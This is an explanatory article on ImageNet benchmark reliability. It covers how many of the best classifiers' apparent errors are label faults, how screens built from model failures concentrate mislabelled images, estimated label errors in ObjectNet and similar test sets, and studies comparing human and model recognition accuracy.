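The best classifiers now miss so few ImageNet images that people can inspect every miss. In 2022 a panel reviewed one large model's apparent mistakes and overturned 44% of them, because the model's answer was acceptable or the label was faulty. Researchers have also built harder tests from images that models miss, and wrong labels collect in these tests. Of the ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all get wrong, 61% are mislabeled. Wrong labels explain part of the low scores on some hard test sets, but very little of the drop on ObjectNet.

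### An expert review of one model's mistakes

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed the mistakes that ViT-3B, a network with 3 billion parameters, made on the 20,000 validation images for which Shankar and colleagues had collected multiple labels. ViT-3B had a multi-label accuracy of 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes. In 221 of those cases, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had judged whether it was correct.

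Five reviewers looked at each of the 221 new answers and discussed every image on which they disagreed. One picture showed a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found that its taxis were the same model with the same design of licence plate, so "taxi" was right. The paper's title comes from a picture of an unbaked bagel, which was labelled "dough" and which ViT-3B called "bagel". For 140 of the new answers, the reviewers accepted the answer or rejected the label. A second pass over the other 536 mistakes overturned more of them and left 378, which raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%.

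The panel then reviewed Greedy Soups, a slightly better model. Greedy Soups made 198 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B had not made, but 92 of them were correct answers or involved images with problematic labels. A new model's score therefore tends to be too low until someone reviews its answers too.

The panel reviewed only images where a model's answer differed from the accepted labels, so it never saw the cases in which a model had repeated a wrong label. The 2026 relabelling suggests that strong supervised classifiers do this often, so 97.9% may be too high.

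Vasudevan and colleagues sorted the 378 remaining mistakes into four kinds.

| Kind of mistake | Example | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: two similar classes confused | A wall clock called a sundial | 64.0 |
| Fine-grained, involving an object outside the thousand classes | A chinchilla, which has no class, called a hamster | 14.3 |
| Spurious correlation: the surroundings suggest an absent object | A desk with a monitor and mouse called a desktop computer | 13.8 |
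| Non-prototypical: an unusual example of its class | A stove called a hamper | 7.9 |

They also rated how bad each mistake was and called 40.7% "major", meaning that anyone who knew the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong. In one of these, ViT-3B classified pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, two breeds of dog, was minor. The major mistakes come to about 154 in 20,000 images, or less than 1%.

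It is less clear whether better models make milder mistakes. Major mistakes made up 35.7% of Greedy Soups' errors, somewhat less than ViT-3B's share, but the difference could easily be chance. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) used a program instead of the panel to classify the errors of 962 models. The program checks, for example, whether the wrong and right answers belong to the same group of look-alike classes, or whether the two classes often appear together in pictures. It treats errors that no such check explains as severe. The share of severe errors fell as accuracy rose, and for man-made objects it fell about three times as fast once multi-label accuracy passed 93%.

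That is better evidence than a comparison of two models, though it depends on what the program counts as an explanation. When an error fits several categories, the program assigns the mildest. It classed 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes as severe, and for the rest, its category matched the human panel's 73% of the time.

### How a failure screen enriches wrong labels

When models score close to the maximum on a test set, researchers often make it harder by keeping only the images that current models get wrong. This is meant to select hard images, such as those of objects that are half hidden or seen from odd angles. But it also selects mislabelled images. If a photo of a kayak is labelled "canoe", every model that correctly answers "kayak" is marked wrong, so the photo stays in the test set.

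Guo measured how often this happens by screening ImageNet's validation images and checking the selected ones against labels from Volkov and colleagues. Those annotators were unsure about 2% of the validation images. Of the 48,912 images with a verdict, 11.1% have a wrong original label. The strictest screen kept only images that all 66 supervised classifiers missed. It selected 1,892 images, and of the 1,833 with a verdict, 61% have a wrong original label.

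Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of images that survive the screen, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. Out of $N$ images, $fN$ survive, and $c\pi N$ of the survivors have a wrong label. The share of wrong labels among survivors is therefore

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here $f = 1{,}833/48{,}912 = 3.75\%$, so

$$c = \frac{\theta f}{\pi} = \frac{0.61 \times 3.75\%}{0.111} \approx 21\%$$

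The same reasoning gives the share of correctly labelled images that survive:

$$\frac{(1-\theta)f}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.39 \times 3.75\%}{0.889} \approx 1.6\%$$

A wrongly labelled image is thus more than twelve times as likely to pass the screen as a correctly labelled one. But the screen still removes 79% of the wrongly labelled images, because at least one of the 66 classifiers gave the same wrong label. Some of these matching answers will come from labelling habits learned from the training images, and others may be wild guesses or the nearest class on the list.

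Less strict filters produce the same pattern. Guo also took the published rules used to select images for two hard test sets and applied them to ImageNet's validation images. ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated pictures, kept images that four models all misclassified. ImageNet-Hard kept images that the image-text model CLIP misclassified under all 324 framings Taesiri and colleagues tried. The last two columns of the table follow from the identity above.

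| Screen, applied to ImageNet's validation images | Images that survive (%) | Survivors with a wrong label (%) | Wrongly labelled images that survive (%) | Correctly labelled images that survive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 50-layer ResNet fails | 23.5 | 28 | 59 | 19 |
| Four models fail (ImageNet-D's rule) | 10.8 | 41 | 40 | 7 |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.7 | 61 | 21 | 1.6 |
| CLIP fails on all 324 framings (ImageNet-Hard's rule) | 3.3 | 54 | 16 | 1.7 |

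Across 462 screens, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of surviving images halved. A curve fitted to these screens also worked for screens built from other kinds of model, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. It worked less well on other images. For the ImageNetV2 images that all 66 classifiers missed, the curve predicted that 46% had wrong labels, but the figure was 67% according to Anzaku's relabelling. The size of the effect therefore has to be measured separately for each collection of images.

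Most of the other images that pass the strictest screen are also unsuitable for a hard test. Another 26% are correctly labelled but show several listed objects, so a model may have been marked wrong for naming a different one. Only 11%, or 204 images, are correctly labelled, show a single listed class, and have no model naming a class that is present.

These figures depend on the relabelling, and annotators make mistakes too. When annotators re-examined disputed images for Kisel and colleagues, they found that 50.6% of the corrections that had replaced ImageNet's label with a single other label were completely wrong. ImageNet's label was not always right in those cases, since the annotators sometimes settled on a third answer. Even if half of the labels Guo counted as wrong were really correct, about 30% of the survivors would still be mislabelled, well above the average for all images. By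 the independent labels of Beyer and colleagues, 69% of the survivors are mislabelled, compared with 15.7% of all images.

An older study, *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021), seems to disagree. It compared 11 very different models and found that practically all of them got the same 11.5% of the validation images wrong. It concluded that label errors played only a minor part. However, the study identified label errors automatically, by flagging images to whose labels a model gave a low probability, while Guo relied on people who had relabelled every image. Its screen was also milder. By Guo's figures, if a screen keeps about 11% of the images, around 40% of those should have wrong labels, so most of the "impossible" images would be correctly labelled.

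Meding and colleagues also showed people pairs of images, one that all the networks got right and one that they all got wrong. People picked out the image the networks got right 81% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The images that networks miss therefore often look difficult to people too, because of clutter, an odd object or a label that doesn't seem to fit.

### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues knew their screen would collect doubtful labels and tried to remove them. They started with 13,925 images CLIP had failed on, drawn from ImageNet, versions of ImageNet with added fog, snow and other corruptions, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, and two collections of sketches and artistic renditions. After they threw out obviously useless pictures, one author inspected the rest and flagged 3,133 as ambiguous. Two groups of students, 41 in all, voted on these, and the team removed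 2,280. It removed another 370 whose classes have near-duplicates, such as "tub" and "bathtub". The finished set has 10,980 images, and the team estimated by inspection that 14.7% of the labels were still wrong.

Guo's audit found a much higher figure. About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, so Guo could match those pictures to the validation images and look up the new labels. For 32% of the 5,464 matched images with a verdict, none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts is correct.

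Nobody had relabelled the other half, so a volunteer judged a sample of 200 images without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer decided on 143 and rejected 41% of their labels. Combining the two halves gives an estimate of about 36% wrong labels for the whole set. On test images with known answers, the volunteer had missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and never rejected a correct one. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to 44%, but the adjustment is uncertain because the miss rate comes from only 14 images.

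The volunteer decided on only 32 of the ObjectNet pictures in the set and rejected the labels of 66% of those, so this figure needs particular care. Some of the rejected labels may be correct names for objects that nobody could recognise, because ObjectNet's labels record what each worker was asked to photograph.

Correcting the labels changes the best scores little. Guo rescored 103 models on the matched images that show at least one listed class, and accepted only classes that Volkov's annotators had found. The best model went from 64.3% to 65.3%. Rescoring turned 26% of its former errors into correct answers, which added about 9 points. It also turned 13% of its former successes into errors, which removed about 8 points, because the model had matched labels for things that were not in the picture. On 697 other images, which show none of the thousand classes, the same model had matched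 the stored label 51% of the time. The ranking of the models also hardly changed, and none of the top ten moved more than two places.

### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A was also built by keeping images that models got wrong, but it has far fewer wrong labels. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to mix up, leaving out near-identical dog breeds and overlapping pairs such as "bee" and "honeycomb". They downloaded new photographs, mainly from Flickr and the wildlife photo-sharing site iNaturalist. They deleted any photograph that either of two 50-layer ResNets got right in any of ten crops, or for which either gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They also limited how often any one confusion between classes could appear. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear pictures that each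 showed a single class.

The dragonfly class began with 81,413 photographs. Keeping only those the networks got wrong left 8,925, limiting repeated confusions reduced that to 1,452, and the students chose 80 of these. The full set has 7,500 images. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, got about 2% of them right, while ordinary classifiers get at least 90% right on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes.

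Guo's volunteer also judged 200 of these images, reached a decision on 140, and found wrong labels on 10% of those 140, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 16%. The share is 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole and 6.5% for its pictures of the same 200 classes, so the audit didn't detect a higher rate of wrong labels in these images. The rate could still be much higher, because the volunteer was unsure about the other 60 images. If all 60 labels were wrong, the share would be 37%.

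Part of the explanation is that the ResNets could answer only with the 200 chosen classes. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet's own pictures of these classes, 2.3% survived and 24% of the survivors had a wrong label. With all thousand classes allowed, 6.9% survived and 28% of those had a wrong label. Restricting the answers made the screen look three times as strict but didn't raise the share of wrong labels among the survivors. Still, 24% is well above 6.5%, so the students' selection by hand probably accounts for much of the drop to 10%. The photographs also came from different sources than ImageNet's, so their labels may have been better or worse to begin with.

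ImageNet-A is no longer hard for the best models. On a random sample of 600 of its images, the best of Guo's 103 models got 91.5% right. The low scores in 2019 were therefore due far more to weaknesses in the networks of that time than to bad labels.

### Wrong labels in ObjectNet and other derived sets

Most of the test sets that use ImageNet's classes have not been relabelled. Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in these sets from the answers of two models, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2. They took the ImageNet images on which the two models agreed and measured how often the shared answer contradicted the new labels. They then did the same on each derived set, using its own labels, and attributed any excess over the ImageNet rate to wrong labels in that set.

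For ObjectNet, the models agreed on 11,916 of the 18,574 images in the overlap classes. Their shared answer contradicted the label 8.96% of the time, compared with 5.30% on ImageNet's pictures of the same classes. The estimate is

$$(0.0896 - 0.0530) \times 11{,}916 \approx 436$$

wrong labels, or 2.3% of the images.

| Test set | Images | Shared answers wrong on ImageNet (%) | Shared answers that contradict the set's label (%) | Estimated wrong labels | Share of the set (%) |
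|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 4.74 | 11.15 | 436 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 2.57 | 14.80 | 433 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 30,000 | 2.97 | 4.99 | 456 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 4.74 | 13.38 | 2,861 | 5.6 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 5.30 | 8.96 | 436 | 2.3 |
| CounterAnimal (animals in varied surroundings) | 13,334 | 1.95 | 4.76 | 293 | 2.2 |

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, assuming that the models behave alike on ImageNet and on the derived sets. To see what the assumption does, let $m$ be the share of these images with a wrong label and $e$ the share on which the models' shared answer is wrong. If each picture shows one listed object and the answer contradicts the label, at least one of the two must be wrong. The share of contradictions is then at most $m + e$, which gives

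$$m \ge 8.96\% - e$$

for ObjectNet. The estimate of 436 comes from setting $e$ to ImageNet's 5.30%. If the unusual rooms and angles raised $e$ to 7%, the bound would fall to 234 images, and at 8.96% it would vanish. The two models would only have to be wrong together 1.7 times as often, relative to how often they agree. For ImageNet-A it would take an increase of almost six times.

A 1.7-fold increase is quite plausible. If both models are right on 75% of ImageNet images and both wrong on 7%, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the images they both get wrong, then they share a wrong answer on 4.2% of all images. That is 5.3% of their shared answers, as observed. On ObjectNet, the shared answer matches the label for 58.4% of images and contradicts it for 5.75%. If every label were correct, both models would have to be wrong on 9.6% of images, at the same 60% rate. A shift that lowers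 the share of images both models get right from 75% to 58.4% could easily raise the share both get wrong from 7% to 9.6%.

Meding and colleagues cite measurements in which pairs of networks made many of the same errors even on shifted images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means identical error patterns, the pairs scored 0.48 to 0.67. Volkov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 because their errors on ImageNet overlap little, which should make shared mistakes rarer, but they did not test whether this holds on ObjectNet.

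Another problem is that ObjectNet stores only one label per picture. The shared answer counts as correct on ImageNet if it names any listed object that the annotators found, but on ObjectNet, naming another object in the room counts as a contradiction. Neither the answer nor the label is wrong in such a case, so this too would make 436 too high. The problem should matter less for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose pictures of a single class.

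The true number could also be higher than 436. The method leaves out the 6,658 ObjectNet images on which the two models disagree, and it misses any wrong label that both models also predict. People have relabelled ImageNetV2, so the method can be checked there. By Anzaku's labels, 11.9% of ImageNetV2's original labels are wrong, far more than the estimated 4.4%. That is reassuring, but the assumption was most likely to hold on ImageNetV2 because its photographs closely resemble ImageNet's.

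Guo's audit of ImageNet-Hard offers a rough comparison for ObjectNet. About 1,400 of that set's images come from ObjectNet, judging by their share of a random sample. Two multimodal language models both rejected the labels of 36% of these images, or roughly 500. That is close to Volkov's estimate, though again some of the pictures may be unrecognisable rather than mislabelled. A few hundred wrong labels in ObjectNet is a reasonable guess, but there could be fewer than 436.

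### How much of a low score wrong labels can explain

Wrong labels lower a model's measured accuracy most when the model never matches any of them. In that case, if the measured accuracy is $A$ and a share $m$ of the labels is wrong, the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled images is $A/(1-m)$.

ResNet-152 scored 29% on ObjectNet. If 2.3% of the labels were wrong, its accuracy on the correctly labeled pictures would be at most 29.7%, and if 10% were wrong, it would be at most 32%. For that accuracy to reach the roughly 70% that ResNet-152 scores on ImageNet's pictures of the same classes, 59% of ObjectNet's labels would have to be wrong. Nothing suggests an error rate that high. ObjectNet's makers also didn't choose pictures based on whether models failed on them, so there is no reason to expect wrong labels to have collected there.

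On ImageNet-Hard, wrong labels could matter much more. The best classifier that Taesiri and colleagues tested, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.0% there and 88.4% on ImageNet. If 36% of the labels are wrong and it matched none of them, it would score 61% on the correctly labeled images, so wrong labels could account for at most 22 of the 49 points between the two scores. With the higher estimate of 44%, the limit rises to 31 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because models match some of the wrong labels, as the rescoring of ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet half showed.

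Guo tested more directly whether hard images remain hard once people have checked them, and found that many do. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed, and tested 36 models that had not been used to select them. These models averaged 79% on the whole validation set and 22% on the hard images, where about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. Both relabellings, done by separate groups of people, confirmed that 444 of the hard images showed only the labelled class. On those, the models averaged 44%, and the best reached 70%. Keeping only the confirmed images closed 22 points of the 57-point gap, partly because it removed pictures with several objects.

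## How accurately people recognise the same images

The human error rate that He and colleagues claimed to beat in 2015 comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 images. He made most of his mistakes because he didn't know the thousand classes well enough. In a later trial, five people who had trained for two months recognised objects more accurately than the best models of 2020, but most of them were less accurate than the models on animals. Given a second or two to look, people also recognise objects in unusual poses much better than most models do. The best models now match or beat people on artificially distorted photographs.

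### Where the 5.1% came from

Karpathy, then at Stanford, built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each class. The list put similar classes next to each other, and the user could also search it by name. The user picked five classes for each image, so the score could be compared with a model's top-5 error.

Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, describes how hard it was to find labellers. The lab considered Mechanical Turk workers and then paid students, but the task was too difficult even for colleagues who had worked on the competition. Karpathy used the predictions of GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, to cut the list of classes to about 100, but people still had error rates of up to 13–15%. Karpathy then did most of the work alone, practising on 500 validation images before labelling 1,500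 test images at about one a minute.

Russakovsky and colleagues report error rates of 5.1% for Karpathy and 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. A second person, who practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. On the 204 images that both people labelled, Karpathy made 11 errors and the second person made 24.

With 1,500 images, the 95% confidence interval around the first labeller's 5.1% error rate runs from about 4.1% to 6.3%. The 4.94% that He and colleagues reported is well inside that interval, so their result did not show that the system was better than even this one person. ResNet's 3.57%, later the same year, is below it. But the interval reflects only chance in the choice of images. The choice of person mattered far more, as the second labeller's 12.0% error rate shows.

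Russakovsky and colleagues also sorted Karpathy's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 by cause. The table leaves out wrong labels and rarer causes.

| Cause of the error | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Not realising that the class was on the list | 18 | – |
| Too few example pictures of the class | 4 | – |
| Several listed objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
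| Object very small or thin | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, statue, toy or other abstract version | 0 | 6 |

The first three causes are gaps in knowledge, and they account for 50 of Karpathy's 76 errors. Without them, Karpathy's error rate would have been 26 in 1,500, or 1.7%. Leaving out GoogLeNet's seven confusions of breeds and species would only have lowered its rate from 6.8% to 6.3%. Sorting errors by cause takes judgement, and a network's mistakes are harder to explain than a person's, but the difference is large. Karpathy never missed an object because it was small, and Russakovsky and colleagues suggest that people infer such objects from their surroundings, for example that a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand are probably a quill.

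### A year-long trial with five people

Shankar and colleagues tested five people, labelled A to E, after trying to fill the gaps in their knowledge. A, B and C first spent three months making 182,597 judgements to build the multi-label answer key for some 40,000 images. After a six-month break, D and E joined them for two months of training on 3,000 other ImageNet images. They practised, with immediate feedback, on groups whose members people confuse, such as terriers or monkeys, and wrote a guide to telling 431 of the classes apart. A dog-show judge with 20 years of experience helped with the hardest breeds.

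The test had 1,000 images from each dataset, in random order and balanced across the classes. While labelling, people could consult the guide and 100 training images per class. They spent a median of 26 seconds on an image, but up to 40 minutes on a few. The whole test took a median of 36 hours. The scores below are multi-label accuracies. The last two columns give 95% confidence intervals, and the drops are differences between unrounded scores.

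| Model or person | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Drop (points) | Interval, ImageNet | Interval, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 81.8–86.4 | 73.2–78.7 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 91.9–95.0 | 86.5–90.6 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 | 94.0–96.7 | 87.9–91.8 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 90.0–93.5 | 89.6–93.2 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 | 93.1–96.0 | 92.6–95.6 |
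| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 | 94.9–97.3 | 95.9–98.1 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 | 94.3–96.9 | 93.7–96.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 | 96.0–98.2 | 95.6–97.9 |

On ImageNet, people and the best models were about equally accurate. The interval for FixRes, the strongest model, overlaps those for Persons B, C, D and E and lies wholly above Person A's. Because the people and models labelled the same images, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing intervals. It uses only the images that one got right and the other got wrong. A paired test of Person E against FixRes gave a p-value of 0.037. This is weak evidence of a difference, since E was the best of five people and Shankar and colleagues chose the comparison after seeing the scores.

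The evidence that people can outperform FixRes is much stronger on ImageNetV2. The confidence intervals of participants C, D and E lie above that of FixRes, and B also outperformed it in a paired test (p = 0.0002). Every model's accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points from the original ImageNet, while no person's fell by as much as 1 point.

All five people helped write the study, so they were unusually motivated. A, B and C had also seen every test image before, along with its accepted labels. Memory doesn't seem to have helped them much, because they averaged 94.3% on ImageNet, while D and E, who had not seen the images, averaged 96.5%.

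A more serious problem is that the people who took the test also decided which answers were right, and afterwards reviewed the human answers that no model had given. They could not look up their own answers, and model answers were mixed in with the human ones. But if the group misunderstood a class, the mistake would appear in both the guide and the answer key, and each person would get credit for it. This could favour people by a point or so on ImageNet, where the scores are close. It could hardly explain the gap between people and models on ImageNetV2 unless such mistakes mattered much more there.

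Models have improved since. EVA-02 scores 96.3% on the ImageNet images that Shankar's team labelled, about the same as the best people scored on the 1,000 images they were tested on.

### Animals and objects scored apart

The overall scores hide an important difference. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 590 are inanimate objects and 410 are living things. Shankar and colleagues report accuracy on the objects separately, and accuracy on living things follows from it. If each class counts equally, the overall score is 0.59 times the score on objects plus 0.41 times the score on living things. For Person C on ImageNet, this gives

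$$\frac{96.2 - 0.59 \times 99.1}{0.41} \approx 92\%$$

for living things. The last two columns of the table contain these estimates, which could easily be off by 2 or 3 points because they rest on about 410 images each.

| Model or person | Objects, ImageNet (%) | Objects, ImageNetV2 (%) | Living things, ImageNet (%) | Living things, ImageNetV2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixRes | 95.0 | 89.1 | 96 | 90 |
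| Person A | 97.0 | 96.7 | 85 | 83 |
| Person B | 98.3 | 97.8 | 90 | 88 |
| Person C | 99.1 | 99.8 | 92 | 92 |
| Person D | 98.8 | 98.4 | 91 | 90 |
| Person E | 98.8 | 97.0 | 95 | 96 |

Even the least accurate person recognised objects better than the best model did. Person C, the most accurate, got more than 99% of objects right on both image sets. C had seen the images before, but D, who had not, did nearly as well. On living things in ImageNet, the model FixRes was more accurate than A to D and about as accurate as E, despite the people's two months of training.

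All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models in the study got the same 27 images wrong, and 19 of those show objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two images, both of dogs, are in both groups.

A single accuracy score combines specialist knowledge that most people have never needed, such as how to tell a kuvasz from a Great Pyrenees, with skills that nearly everyone has, such as recognising a cup from an odd angle. A model can therefore reach "human level" by being better than people at dog breeds and worse at everyday objects. This would be a problem for a robot that clears tables, but not for an app that identifies dogs. Shankar and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on dogs, other animals and objects separately.

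### Why people did not find ImageNetV2 harder

Engstrom's team concluded that ImageNetV2's images were harder than ImageNet's, but the five people in Shankar's study scored about the same on both sets. Their scores were near 100%, which left little room for a difference to show, so the new images may have been slightly harder for them too.

One test of this explanation uses the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, on which an equal increase in difficulty lowers everyone's score by the same amount. The three models in the table fell by 0.31, 0.33 and 0.44 on this scale, an average of about 0.36. A fall of 0.36 would have taken Person C's accuracy from 96.2% to 92.1%. It would have lowered the five people's accuracy by 4.8 points on average, but their accuracy fell by about 0.5. Allowing for chance in the choice of images, their true average drop could be as large as 2.5 points, which is still less than 4.8.

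Both findings can hold because they measure different things. Crowd workers glanced at a grid of 48 pictures and ticked the ones that seemed to fit, while Shankar's labellers studied one picture at a time, with a guide and no time limit. An object that is half hidden or an odd example of its kind may get fewer ticks but still be recognisable to someone who looks for 26 seconds. People's remaining errors were mostly about animals, where a clear photograph doesn't much help someone who doesn't know the breed.

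If this is right, the new photographs are harder for crowd workers and models to recognise at a glance, but no harder for people who take their time. Asking trained people to label both sets under a time limit would test this explanation.

### What a human ceiling can mean

"Human level" could mean the accuracy of an ordinary person, a trained expert or a group whose members pool their answers, and on ImageNet these are very different standards. Karpathy's colleagues, who had almost no practice, had error rates of up to 15%. The winning model of 2013 had an error rate of 11.7%, so measured against these colleagues, models reached human level two years before He and colleagues announced it. In 2014, GoogLeNet still made more errors than Karpathy himself.

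Karpathy wrote in 2015 that people can lower their error rate by putting in more effort and expertise. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get it down to 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit.

Russakovsky and colleagues estimated how well two people could do together by counting an image as correct if either of their two labellers got it right. The pair's error rate was 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same 204 images. The estimate is generous, since the pair had up to ten guesses per image instead of five, and a real pair would have to decide whose answer to trust. By the same rule, the five people in Shankar's study together got all but 10 of 2,000 images right, and the 72 models together got all but 27 right.

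A consensus of experts is also a problematic standard for comparison, because the answer key is itself such a consensus. Volkov and colleagues regard people working together with language models as the current upper limit on label quality for a dataset of this size. A group that writes the key scores 100% by definition, and a model that correctly identifies something the group missed is marked wrong. Accuracy against human labels therefore can't show that a model is better than the people who wrote them, though it can show that the model has reached the level of a given person.

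### The 95% figure for ObjectNet

ObjectNet contains only household objects that nearly everyone can name, whereas ImageNet's animals make it a poor test of everyday vision. Barbu and colleagues report a preliminary result in which seven annotators were about 95% correct on ObjectNet, compared with a top-1 accuracy of 29% for ResNet-152.

The human and model figures come from different tasks. The annotators said which objects were present in a scene, so a person who listed a kettle, a plate and a banana would be right whichever one was the label. A model's top-1 answer is a single object. Top-5 accuracy is closer to the annotators' task, but it fell by as much as top-1 accuracy between ImageNet and ObjectNet, so the difference in tasks cannot account for most of the gap.

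The images that people consistently got wrong mostly showed unusual examples of a class or views that hide the object's shape, such as a long object seen end-on. The checkers deliberately kept difficult pictures, so some of these images may be unrecognisable and a perfect score on ObjectNet may be impossible.

### How long people need to look

In a 2023 study, Mayo and colleagues gave people a task more like a classifier's. They took 50 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, cropped 50 images per class from each dataset around the object, and showed each one for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A patterned image called a mask followed immediately to stop the viewer's brain from processing the picture further. The viewer then chose one of the 50 class names, with no time limit. After the team removed faulty images, 4,771 remained. Seven people classified each image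 at each duration, giving 200,382 answers from 2,647 online workers.

An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of the viewers name it correctly. By this measure, ImageNet and ObjectNet were about equally hard, and nearly 90% of the images in both were easy. The difference between models' scores on the two datasets was larger for images with longer minimum viewing times, while people showed no such difference. Cropping the images removed the clutter that Borji blamed for part of the models' trouble with ObjectNet, so the remaining gap must come from the objects themselves, their poses or the quality of the pictures.

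The online workers got about 90% right when they viewed the images for 10 seconds. Mayo and colleagues suspected that distraction caused the errors, so they repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 12 people and 200 of the images. There, accuracy at 10 seconds was nearly 100%, and it stayed high even for images that had needed long viewing online.

That last result rests on little data. Each of the 12 people saw each image once, at one duration, so the 10-second condition produced only a few hundred answers. If about a tenth of the images were hard, only a few dozen of those answers were for hard images. Seven viewers are also too few to measure the difficulty of a single image reliably. If 40% of people can name an image at 100 milliseconds, there is still a 29% chance that at least four of the seven will get it right. The comparison between whole datasets is more reliable, since such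 errors largely average out over thousands of images.

It is unclear what makes an image slow to recognise. Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between the viewing time people needed and ImageNet-X's labels for pose, lighting and similar properties. They also found that a ResNet-50 learned the slow images later in training and was fooled by smaller alterations to them. So the same images are, to some extent, difficult for both people and networks, but people overcome the difficulty by looking longer, while a standard classifier does the same amount of computation for every image.

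### Objects in unusual poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, varied only the pose. They took a 3D model of an object from each of 51 ImageNet classes and rendered it without a background, once upright and in 180 random rotations. They then ran EfficientNet-L2, a strong classifier, on all the rotations, and for each object kept one rotation it classified correctly and, if there was one, another it misclassified. This gave 51 upright and 96 rotated images.

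Twenty-four students in Finland chose between the right name for each image and a wrong one that EfficientNet had ranked highly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Half of them first saw the images for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, with a mask after each image. They then saw the same images again without a time limit and took about 2 seconds on average.

| Viewer | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) |
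|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five supervised classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SigLIP (image-text model) | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

Rotation made no difference to people who could take their time, but it lowered the classifiers' accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. The classifiers still got between 91% and 100% right when Ollikka and colleagues turned the objects by only 10 degrees, so the computer-generated look of the pictures did not cause the drop. These results support Barbu's claim that rotation alone hurts models, which ObjectNet's own analysis could not establish.

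The size of the gap is partly a product of the selection. Nearly half of the rotated images are there because EfficientNet failed on them, and classifiers tend to fail on the same pictures. On the rotations that EfficientNet had recognised, the other classifiers averaged 80.0%, and on those it had missed, 54.2%. In earlier tests EfficientNet had failed on 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives

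$$0.855 \times 80.0\% + 0.145 \times 54.2\% \approx 76\%$$

as a rough estimate for ordinary random rotations. People still have a clear lead, because they were almost always right on both groups.

People who saw a rotated object for only 40 milliseconds did about as badly as the classifiers, which might suggest that a classifier sees what a person sees at a glance. Ollikka and colleagues checked whether the two made the same mistakes. Suppose that two viewers have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share

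$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

of the images. If the actual share is $c_{\text{obs}}$, their error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of images by chance, so agreement on 79% would give $\kappa = 0.5$. The classifiers were significantly more consistent with one another than with people. For example, they took a stretcher for a matchstick, possibly because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it from its overall shape. People confused a jellyfish with a lampshade, and the classifiers did not, perhaps because they picked up the markings on its body.

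Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6%. The three-dimensional models were available online, so Gemini's training data may have included these objects. Gemini could also have benefited from seeing the two possible answers before judging the image, as people did when there was no time limit, but GPT-4o and Claude also saw the answers first and did worse. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

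### Distorted photographs

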